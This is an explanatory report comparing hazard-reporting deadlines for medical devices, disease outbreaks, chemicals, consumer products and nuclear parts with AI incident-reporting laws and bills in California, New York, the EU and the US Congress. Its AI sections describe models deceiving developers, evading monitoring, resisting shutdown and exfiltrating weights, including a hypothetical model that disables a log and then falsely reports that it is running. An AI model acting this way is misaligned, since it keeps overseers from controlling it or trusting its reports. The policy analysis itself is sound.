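A time limit also needs enforcement. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) examined 4,432,548 first reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

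Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or impossible dates, such as a report that arrived before the company knew about the event. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, includes this 15.5% in its count of "over 1.2 million" reports that missed the deadline. Only about 600,500 reports, or 13.5%, have dates that show they were late. Of these, 1,004 were reports of deaths, about 7% of all the death reports in the study.

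The true figure could be higher. Manufacturers had to report some of the events within five working days, but the FDA's database doesn't show which, as MedTech Dive points out. A report that took 20 days therefore counts as on time in the study even if it was two weeks late. The study also couldn't count events that manufacturers never reported.

*Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) attributes 54.8% of the late reports to three companies: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the lowest-risk class.

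Late reports often arrived in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 of them, or 7%. Its manufacturer had steadily sent other reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. In AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said this pattern suggests companies might be "sitting on this information", though perhaps not in a nefarious way.

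Becton Dickinson gave a more innocent explanation, telling MedTech Dive that its late reports came from 2 million service records, dating back to 2018, that it had reviewed after an inspection in March 2020. If so, the people responsible for reporting may not have known about these events for years. But the 30-day limit starts when any employee has the information, and the technicians who wrote the records were presumably employees. The explanation supports strict rules about awareness, because if the limit started only when the reporting department read the records, a company would have a reason not to read them.

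The FDA can't easily tell that a report is overdue, because only the manufacturer knows that the event happened. Even after the report arrives, the FDA depends on a date that the manufacturer supplies, and nearly one report in six had no usable date. Everhart and colleagues suggest requiring a valid date on every electronic report, publishing the names of companies that are often late, and using warning letters and penalties more often. They also want the FDA to look for problems itself in hospital and insurance records, which would make it less dependent on manufacturers.

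Enforcement takes staff as well as legal powers. The FDA could already seize products, seek fines or ask for criminal prosecutions, yet over 400,000 reports arrived more than six months after the reporting company learned of the problem. In February 2025 the US government dismissed about 180 employees of the FDA's device centre and later reinstated some.

### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

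Infectious-disease authorities can't wait for certainty either, because a patient may infect others while a laboratory tests a blood sample. In England, a doctor must notify the local authorities when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a patient has a listed disease. Public health officials tell doctors not to wait for laboratory confirmation. The doctor has three days to send the notification form and must telephone within 24 hours if the case is urgent.

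To keep these suspicions separate from established facts, officials use a case definition, a set of criteria for deciding who counts as a case. Many definitions have several grades. The World Health Organization (WHO) has used these for outbreaks of Ebola, an often fatal virus:

| Label | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Suspected case | Sudden high fever and contact with a case or a sick animal, or sudden high fever and at least three listed symptoms, or unexplained bleeding, or a sudden unexplained death |
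| Probable case | A suspected case whom a clinician has evaluated, or a suspected case who died before anyone took a sample and had a link to a confirmed case |
| Confirmed case | A suspected or probable case with a positive laboratory test |
| Non-case | A suspected or probable case with a negative laboratory test |

Suppose a farmer in an area with an Ebola outbreak suddenly develops a high fever, a headache, vomiting and diarrhoea. He is a suspected case, so a health worker reports and isolates him. After a doctor examines him, he becomes a probable case. A positive blood test would confirm the case, but his first test is negative. Ebola can be undetectable in the first three days of illness, so the laboratory tests him again later. If the second result is also negative, officials discard the case, and the farmer probably had another illness, such as malaria.

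If the patient had died and his family had buried him before anyone took a sample, he might have remained a probable case permanently. The official total for the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo was 3,470 cases, 3,317 confirmed and 153 probable.

A suspected case is enough to report and isolate someone, but the final count includes only probable and confirmed cases. The health worker did nothing wrong by reporting the farmer, who didn't have Ebola, and officials can correct the record by changing the case's label. A company that has to declare whether its product is dangerous has no equivalent of the "suspected" category.

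A drawback of grades is that case counts depend on the definition used. On 12 February 2020, the Chinese province of Hubei began to count Covid-19 patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive test. It added 14,840 cases that day, 13,332 of them from the new category. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the epidemic had suddenly begun to spread much faster.

The system also depends on a good test for the disease. If nobody has identified the disease, officials can still define suspected cases by symptoms, place and date, but they can't confirm or discard them. A report of suspected deception in an AI model would likewise remain "suspected", because there is no good test for deception.

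### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 countries, require governments to notify the WHO of any event, such as an outbreak, that "may constitute" a public health emergency of international concern. Only the WHO's director-general can declare such an emergency, so a government doesn't have to decide whether an event is one before reporting it.

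For a few diseases, including smallpox and polio caused by the wild virus, a single case is always notifiable. For other events, officials use the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the regulations, which consists of four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

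Any two yes answers make the event notifiable. With fewer, officials don't notify yet but should reassess the event when they learn more. An outbreak can therefore qualify by being serious and unusual, even if nobody knows whether it will spread abroad.

National authorities have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, have no time limit for deciding whether a defect matters. Delays can still occur before the 48 hours begin, because the clock starts only when a report reaches the national authorities, and a local official who fears trouble may not pass one on.

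Officials may have too little information to answer the questions. If so, the regulations let a country consult the WHO, keeping it informed and asking for advice without making a formal notification or first deciding how bad the event is. Countries could use consultation as an excuse for not notifying, but the WHO at least learns that something is happening.

### An outbreak with no known cause

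On 31 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, published a notice about 27 people with viral pneumonia, seven of them seriously ill. Many had links to a seafood market. The notice said that investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people, and it didn't identify the virus. The Annex 2 questions can be applied to those facts alone:

| Question | What the notice and earlier experience suggested | Answer |
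|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Seven of 27 patients were seriously ill, and doctors had no specific treatment for an unknown virus | Probably yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knew the cause, which Annex 2 gives as an example of an unusual event | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Wuhan had an international airport, but it was unclear whether the disease passed between people | Unclear |
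| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Countries had restricted travel during the SARS outbreak of 2003 | Probably yes |

Two of the questions could therefore be answered yes before anyone had named the virus, without answering the hardest one, about international spread. A trigger that required evidence of spread between people would have taken much longer to meet.

The WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak from the public notice. The WHO can ask a government to verify a report from any source, and the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, the WHO asked China about the cases, and Chinese officials sent information on 3 January.

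A well-designed trigger can't make a reluctant government report, and the WHO has no power to fine one. Governments also have a reason not to report, because other countries may respond by closing their borders to travellers or goods. The fourth question, on the risk of such restrictions, makes this worse in a way, since a higher risk both strengthens the duty to notify and gives a government more reason to keep quiet. The WHO has the right to act on news reports and other unofficial sources, which partly makes up for governments' silence, but only if somebody outside the government can see the outbreak.

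Countries amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. The amendments let the director-general declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert. They also require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The four questions and the 48-hour and 24-hour limits did not change.

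## Which laws require a report of a hazard before anyone is hurt?

Three American laws require companies to report a danger based on what they have learned, even if it has hurt nobody yet. They cover industrial chemicals, consumer products and parts for nuclear plants. None requires proof, and each limits how long a company can investigate before reporting. The aircraft rule set no such limit when Boeing found the missing cockpit alert on the 737 MAX.

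### Chemicals: reporting before the conclusion

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, they must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless they know the EPA already has the information.

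The EPA originally proposed an even lower standard, which would have required companies to report information that "may suggest" a substantial risk. Commenters questioned its authority to require this. In its 1978 policy statement, the agency dropped the phrase but said that information can reasonably support a conclusion without conclusively proving it, and that such support typically comes before proof.

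Whether a risk is "substantial" depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less weight the company should give to whether anyone is exposed. For cancer, birth defects and nerve damage, the EPA presumes exposure because the chemical is on the market. The chemical's economic benefits don't affect whether a risk is substantial.

Suppose nine of 50 rats given a company's chemical develop tumours, compared with one of 50 untreated rats. If the chemical were harmless, a gap this wide would appear less than 2% of the time. Under EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers updated in July 2025, the company may not hold back this result on the grounds that the tumours are benign or that no worker would ever breathe in so much of the chemical. This applies even though its toxicologists could be right to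 doubt, for either reason, that the chemical causes cancer in people.

The company has 30 calendar days from obtaining the information, a generous reading of "immediately". Until 2003 the limit was 15 working days.

### Which laboratory results count

The EPA offers numerical cut-offs for some tests. One set is based on the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals tested. If the LD50 of a swallowed chemical is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result without considering exposure. Between 50 and 500, the decision depends on how many people might be exposed and to how much of the chemical. Above 500, the result isn't reportable. A computer model of how a chemical spreads isn't reportable by itself, but the company can use it to help interpret real measurements.

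Even preliminary results can be reportable. Researchers often kill some of the animals partway through a long study to examine them, and a significant increase in tumours at that stage is reportable even though the study has years to run. The FDA, by contrast, lets drug sponsors hold back a laboratory result that is too preliminary to interpret. Serious effects are also reportable when the chemical is still in research and development, and the company shouldn't discount them even if it believes nobody is exposed.

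Section 8(e) doesn't require companies to search for dangers or carry out a risk assessment. But they can't avoid the duty to report by ignoring signs of danger, because "known" information includes whatever a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know.

The EPA's policy also covers cases where a manager may withhold a finding. A company's internal procedures should ensure that employees who report a risk learn whether the company passed it on to the agency. If it didn't, the company must also tell them that they have a legally protected right to go to the EPA directly.

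### The audit of overdue studies

By 1991 the EPA had found that some companies would get a worrying result, evaluate it further, and decide that the weight of the evidence was against a real risk. Section 8(e) was supposed to prevent this, and EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) says the companies were "wrongly discounting" their findings. Some companies replied that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, which the EPA denied. They also complained that the high penalties for late reports discouraged companies from going through their old files.

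The agency responded with a one-time offer. A company that signed up would search its files and hand over any study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million, and would face no further penalty for reporting them late. Once a company reached the cap, it could submit its remaining studies without paying more, so it had no financial reason to withhold them.

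Companies initially had until October 1991 to finish the audit, but the EPA later gave extensions to those with many records. By 2000 it had received over 10,000 section 8(e) reports, including those from the audit, according to *TSCA and the Future of Chemical Regulation* (Bergeson, Campbell and Rothenberg, 2000).

A later case suggests that unchecked files can hold a lot of reportable information. After the EPA charged Hewlett-Packard with other violations of the act, the company agreed to audit its facilities and submitted nine substantial-risk reports. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* says each would have been a million-dollar case if the settlement hadn't capped the company's liability for the whole audit at $600,000.

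### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known failure of section 8(e) involved PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. According to the EPA, DuPont had information about PFOA's risks as early as 1981 but didn't report it. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, says its petition alerted the agency. Its statement, published on CSRwire as *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005), says DuPont's studies had shown the chemical in drinking water and newborn babies.

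The EPA filed its first complaint in 2004, 23 years after DuPont obtained the earliest information. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*. Seven of the eight counts were under section 8(e). DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently.

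It was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, but the cash penalty was about 3% of the possible maximum and less than three weeks of Teflon profits. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the EPA could have fined the company up to $313 million, and that Teflon made about $200 million a year in profit. The statute's daily fines are supposed to make a long delay very expensive, but they barely did so in this case.

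Reports can also achieve little after they arrive. During the first Trump administration, the EPA stopped publicly posting the substantial-risk reports it received. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, said 1,240 chemicals were involved. PEER, a group that supports government whistleblowers, sued for the unpublished reports and accused the agency of ignoring the industry's own warnings.

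### Consumer products: ten days to find out

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers everyday goods such as toys and kettles. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

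The commission also limits how long a company can investigate whether it has anything to report, to stop companies from putting off the point at which they know enough to report. The limit is normally 10 working days, and a company can take longer only if it can show that the extra time was reasonable.

The commission also treats the company as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would know, including whatever it would have learned from a reasonably quick investigation. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. Under this rule, a company gains nothing, at least in principle, by leaving complaints unread.

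Suppose the person responsible for safety at a kettle company learns on a Monday that the handles loosened in an endurance test. Two customers have complained about loose handles, but nobody has been scalded. The company normally has 10 working days, until the Monday two weeks later, to test more kettles and inspect the ones that customers returned. If the evidence becomes strong enough on the first Wednesday, the report is due on Thursday, even though some of the 10 days remain. If the company never inspects the returned kettles, the commission will assume after the 10 days that it knows what an inspection would have shown.

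The Code of Federal Regulations tells companies not to delay a report until they are certain a defect exists. The commission urges them to report if they are unsure whether a defect could be a substantial hazard, because they seldom know at first how many people have the product or how badly it could hurt them.

Companies still report late. In January 2023 Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, agreed to pay just over $19 million to settle charges that mostly concerned its failure to report a treadmill hazard immediately. The treadmill could pull people, pets and objects under its rear. Peloton received the first complaints in late 2018, and by the time it reported the hazard it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child. Imputed knowledge made it easier to penalise the company afterwards, but didn't get the hazard reported to the commission in 2018.

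### Nuclear parts: an interim report after 60 days

*Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1977), known as 10 CFR Part 21, gives companies much more time to investigate, but they must report something before that time runs out. It covers companies that build or run nuclear facilities or supply their safety-related parts.

The process starts with a deviation, which is any departure from the technical requirements in a contract or an approved design. Most deviations are presumably harmless, but the company must determine whether each one could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. If it could, the deviation is a defect, and the company must report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

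Suppose a supplier finds that the steel in a batch of valves is softer than its contract required, and finishes documenting this on March 1. It must evaluate the deviation as soon as practicable, and no later than April 30. If it concludes that the valves could fail when a reactor needs them, it has five working days to tell a director or senior officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC. A written report is due within 30 days. The NRC therefore learns of a confirmed defect within about 10 weeks.

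If the supplier can't finish its evaluation by April 30, it must send the NRC an interim report by that date, describing the deviation and saying when it will finish. It only has to admit that it doesn't know yet whether the valves are dangerous, which is much easier for a company to put in writing than that they are, or probably are.

Companies use this option. The NRC's public list, *Part 21 Reports*, includes an April 21, 2026 interim notice from Emerson's Fisher Controls business about a possible deviation in a type of steel, and a further notice on May 15 about the same material.

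Some suppliers can't evaluate a deviation, because the maker of a small part may not know how the part's failure would affect a reactor. These suppliers must tell their customers within five working days of realising this, and the customers must then do the evaluation.

Part 21 also requires companies to keep their evaluations of all deviations for at least five years, including those that found no defect, so the NRC can check decisions not to report. A director or responsible officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can personally face a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

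The rule has two gaps. The 60 days run from "discovery", which Part 21 defines as the completion of the documentation that first identifies the deviation. An engineer who notices soft steel in January but doesn't finish the form until March gives the company two extra months. The interim report also doesn't force the company to finish its evaluation. The NRC's list shows that it received the final evaluation of a gate-valve defect in May 2026 under a case number beginning with 2024, so an evaluation can apparently last well over a year. But the NRC knows about the evaluation meanwhile and can ask questions.

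### What happens when the company is still unsure

| Law | Time to investigate | Time to report | If the company is still unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, section 8(e) | No separate period | 30 days from obtaining the information | It must report if the data reasonably support a conclusion of substantial risk |
| Consumer products, section 15(b) | Normally up to 10 working days | 24 hours | The commission assumes that it knows what a diligent investigation would have found |
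| Nuclear parts, Part 21 | 60 days | 5 working days to tell a senior officer, then 2 days | It must send an interim report by day 60 |

The chemical rule should produce the earliest reports of an ambiguous test result, because it requires the company to send the result before arguing about what it means. But the company must still decide whether the result "reasonably supports" a conclusion, and the EPA's guidance on that phrase isn't binding. A company can therefore disagree with the agency for years, as DuPont did, and claim that it was following the law.

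The consumer rule leaves less room for that argument, but the commission has to work out what a reasonable company would have found out and by when, which usually means a dispute about events several years earlier.

A missed interim report is much easier to prove. An NRC inspector who finds a record of a deviation dated March 1, no completed evaluation by April 30 and no interim report can establish a violation without any expertise in steel. But the inspector needs the record to exist, and under all three laws the company creates it.

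## What must AI developers report now, and what would pending bills add?

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. These laws mostly apply after somebody has been hurt, so a company that finds a dangerous trait in a test usually has no incident to report. Some of its findings may still reach an authority in a periodic risk summary. Two bills in the US House of Representatives would require earlier reports. In October 2026 the White House also demanded disclosure without waiting for Congress.

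### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An event qualifies if it fits one of four descriptions:

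1. Somebody accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under several further conditions.

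Developers must therefore report stolen weights or loss of control only if somebody is injured. Even the theft of the world's most capable model would not be a critical safety incident if the thieves had not yet used it.

The second category seems to require harm on a much larger scale. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

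Only the deception category requires no harm, but it combines five conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques.
- It used them against its developer, so deceiving a customer doesn't count.
- It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The way it happened demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

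The developer whose model switched off a log in four of 800 test runs, then told its operators that the log was running, could reasonably decide that it has nothing to report. If the runs were an ordinary test of coding skill, the developer can't rely on the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. Switching off a log interferes with monitoring, and the false statement may count as a deceptive technique. But the last condition is much harder to meet, because four odd runs would have to *demonstrate* a material increase in the risk of a disaster that injures more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. A pilot in Europe, by contrast, reports a listed event because it "may" represent a significant risk.

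If the 800 runs were designed to elicit deception, the developer would not have to report them under this category, whatever the results. The exception makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that tested thoroughly would otherwise have to send the state a report every time they succeeded. But developers are also most likely to first see deception in such tests.

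The list doesn't include dangerous capabilities. A developer that finds its new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon has not had a critical safety incident, because none of the four descriptions fits. Yet the legislature says in the act's opening findings that timely incident reports will help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public.

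California defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. SB 53 also created a labour-law chapter on whistleblowers, which has its own definition. As published by FindLaw, that definition extends the weights category to property damage and covers all foundation models, regardless of the computing threshold. A theft of weights that destroyed a company's servers and hurt nobody would be a critical safety incident under that chapter but not under the reporting duty.

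### When California's 15 days begin

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" or set a standard of evidence for it. This matters little for injuries, which are fairly easy to recognise, but a great deal for deception, which counts as a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could argue that it discovers the incident on the day it concludes that the deception meets this threshold, and the act sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion. Aircraft manufacturers have the same freedom under their 24-hour rule.

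The short form must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, according to the code section published by Counsel Stack. AI developers may amend a report later but don't have to, whereas drug and device companies must send follow-up information.

Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and it or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office can choose whether to review those reports.

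### The summaries of internal risk

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. These summaries are closer to reports of a discovery than incident reports are. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about. The office's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, provides one confidential portal for both the summaries and incident reports.

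This reporting requirement applies even if nobody has been hurt and the company hasn't decided that an incident has occurred. Some of the most worrying behaviour could appear first in internal use, since a developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do. If the developer with the log uses its model to write code and includes the four runs in its assessment of that use, the state might learn about them.

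It might also learn very little. The duty covers a summary of an assessment, and the act doesn't specify how much detail the summary must contain. The company could accurately write, in one sentence, that it found "isolated monitoring failures" and judged the risk low, and that sentence could arrive almost three months after the runs.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This duty does cover capabilities, so the finding about biological weapons should appear there in some form. But the duty is tied to release, so a company that decides its model is too dangerous to release doesn't have to publish anything about it under this provision.

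### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which will be Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's law. In the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident, or learned facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Lawmakers then rewrote much of the act to bring it closer to California's.

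Under a "reasonable belief" standard, a company with strong evidence that its model has injured someone can't wait until its investigators have finished to report it. But the standard applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, which also uses the term "critical safety incident" but gives its own definition. A developer that sells a model nationwide therefore can't assume that if it doesn't have to report an incident in California, it doesn't have to report it in other states.

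### Europe's duty for the most capable models

The EU regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems built for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical care. Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

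That phrase leaves a lot open, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds deadlines. Companies can sign the code as a way to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't sign must still comply by some other means. The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on what happened:

| What happened | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2 days |
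| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company only has to suspect a causal relationship "with reasonable likelihood." It updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days.

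This arrangement closely resembles the rules for drugs and medical devices, with a quick first report, a suspected cause and later corrections. It covers stolen weights much better than California's rules do, because a serious breach can be reportable before the thieves have hurt anyone. But only an incident triggers these reports. A test result that suggests a model *could* steal its own weights belongs in the safety report that a signatory gives the AI Office when it puts a model on the market.

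### Article 73 and the suspected causal link

The EU AI Act's Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. It requires reports of any "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

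The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. It is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. A provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

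Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack low on the list, and the patient dies. The provider must report the death if the system was reasonably likely to be a cause, even if it doesn't know whether an ambulance could have saved the patient or whether a dispatcher had overridden the ranking. The provider may then have to investigate for months, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. American airlines have a similar duty to preserve the wreckage after a crash.

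The outer limits are less strict than they look because the 15 days run from awareness of a "serious incident", and an event counts as one only if the system led to the harm. A provider that hasn't decided what caused the harm could argue that it isn't yet aware of a serious incident. The duty to report a reasonably likely link weakens this argument, but the EU's rule for medical devices addresses the problem more directly by requiring manufacturers to report even when they are unsure.

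Article 73 also leaves some reports to older laws. For example, makers of AI medical devices report under Article 73 only when fundamental rights are breached, and they report patient injuries under the device rules.

The original start date for Article 73 was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Those requirements, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, are in a different chapter of the act from Article 73. Postponing them would therefore not change the reporting duty's start date, but it would make it much less clear which systems the duty covers. The Commission had to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025 but did not publish a draft until late September.

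### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal in the US House of Representatives is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill's list of critical safety incidents closely follows California's, but it omits the injury requirement from two categories. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control". A company would therefore have to report stolen weights when it found out about the theft, while there might still be time to limit the damage.

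The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control," and the term is harder to apply when nobody has been injured. If a model ignores an instruction to stop and engineers cut its power 10 seconds later, one lawyer could call that a loss of control and another a successful shutdown. In California the question arises only after an injury, but under the FRONTIER Act the answer would determine whether a report was due.

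The deception category keeps all five of California's conditions, including the exception for evaluations. The definition of catastrophic risk adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". Neither change would make the four odd runs clearly reportable.

A developer would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The period would begin when the developer learns those facts, even if it hasn't yet concluded that there was an incident. If a monitoring engineer has records showing that a stranger downloaded the weights, the company would find it hard to argue that it needed another month to decide whether this was theft. The bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, whereas the device rules count any employee's.

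Under the separate rule for emergencies, a developer that "discovers" an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The word "discovers" seems to require firmer knowledge than the wording of the non-emergency rule, which is odd because the emergency duty is more urgent.

Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so a report 30 days late could in theory cost $30 million. State attorneys general could request the reports and could sue. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that California's office lacks.

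### Reports from outside verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would come from outside verifiers as well as developers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how they manage catastrophic risk and report to the government at least every six months. This requirement would apply to companies that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

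It would also have to send an extra report if it determined that new information, new capabilities or changes to the model had made its last assessment invalid. Congress gave aircraft manufacturers a similar duty after the 737 MAX crashes. Here the duty would fall on an outsider, who has less reason to play down a bad result.

The verifier would have seven days to send the extra report, again counted from its own determination, which has no deadline. If it determined that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. Because the bill gives verifiers access to records on request, they could see the 800 test runs only if they knew to ask for them.

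### A bill that covers capabilities and near misses

The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, goes further. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored it, and the text dates from June 2026. A developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The bill lists these kinds:

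- behaviour expressing that a model is attempting to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- theft of weights, a credible attempted theft, or a model's attempt to move weights outside a testing environment
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks
- evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research
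- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- near misses involving any of these
- anything else that the secretary of commerce adds by regulation

The developer with the log would probably have to report under this bill, which covers deceiving operators and doesn't require evidence of a catastrophic risk. The phrase "behaviour expressing that the model is attempting" to deceive is awkward, but it focuses on what the model visibly does, so the developer may not have to prove what the model intended.

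The exception for tests is also much narrower than California's. Behaviour is exempt only if it came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour "is not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". To withhold a result from a deception test, a developer would have to conclude that the model would not behave similarly in real use. Deciding whether a model is "deceptive" is difficult because it raises the same speculative question, but here, as under the American device rules, uncertainty favours reporting.

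The drawback would probably be a great many reports, because AI agents get round safeguards in small ways during ordinary work and the behaviour category has no minimum level of seriousness. A company with hundreds of millions of transcripts could find thousands of cases. The secretary would have to describe the categories clearly and avoid undue burdens, so regulations might narrow the behaviour category.

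### Two difficulties with reporting a capability

The AI Incident Reporting Act would create a duty to report discoveries related to weapons and cyberattacks. If novices in an uplift trial made much more progress towards making a dangerous virus with a model's help, the company would have seven days to report the result, even if it had not released the model.

But the duty begins when reportable activity "has occurred", and a capability doesn't occur on a particular day. The developer might suspect it after the first trial but not be convinced until the third. The bill also doesn't make clear whether each new model with a similar capability needs its own report. If each one does, reporting would become a routine part of releasing a powerful model. That might be useful to the government, but would do little to help it identify unusual models.

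The category for AI research covers evidence that a model "when unprompted" has shown the ability to speed up such research. Models usually work in response to a prompt of some kind, so a literal reading would exclude a model that doubled the speed of a laboratory's research because engineers asked it to.

### Near misses saved by luck

Moran's bill defines a near miss more carefully. An event would qualify if serious harm was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. The bill's examples include a third party's actions and a user's lack of ability or intent.

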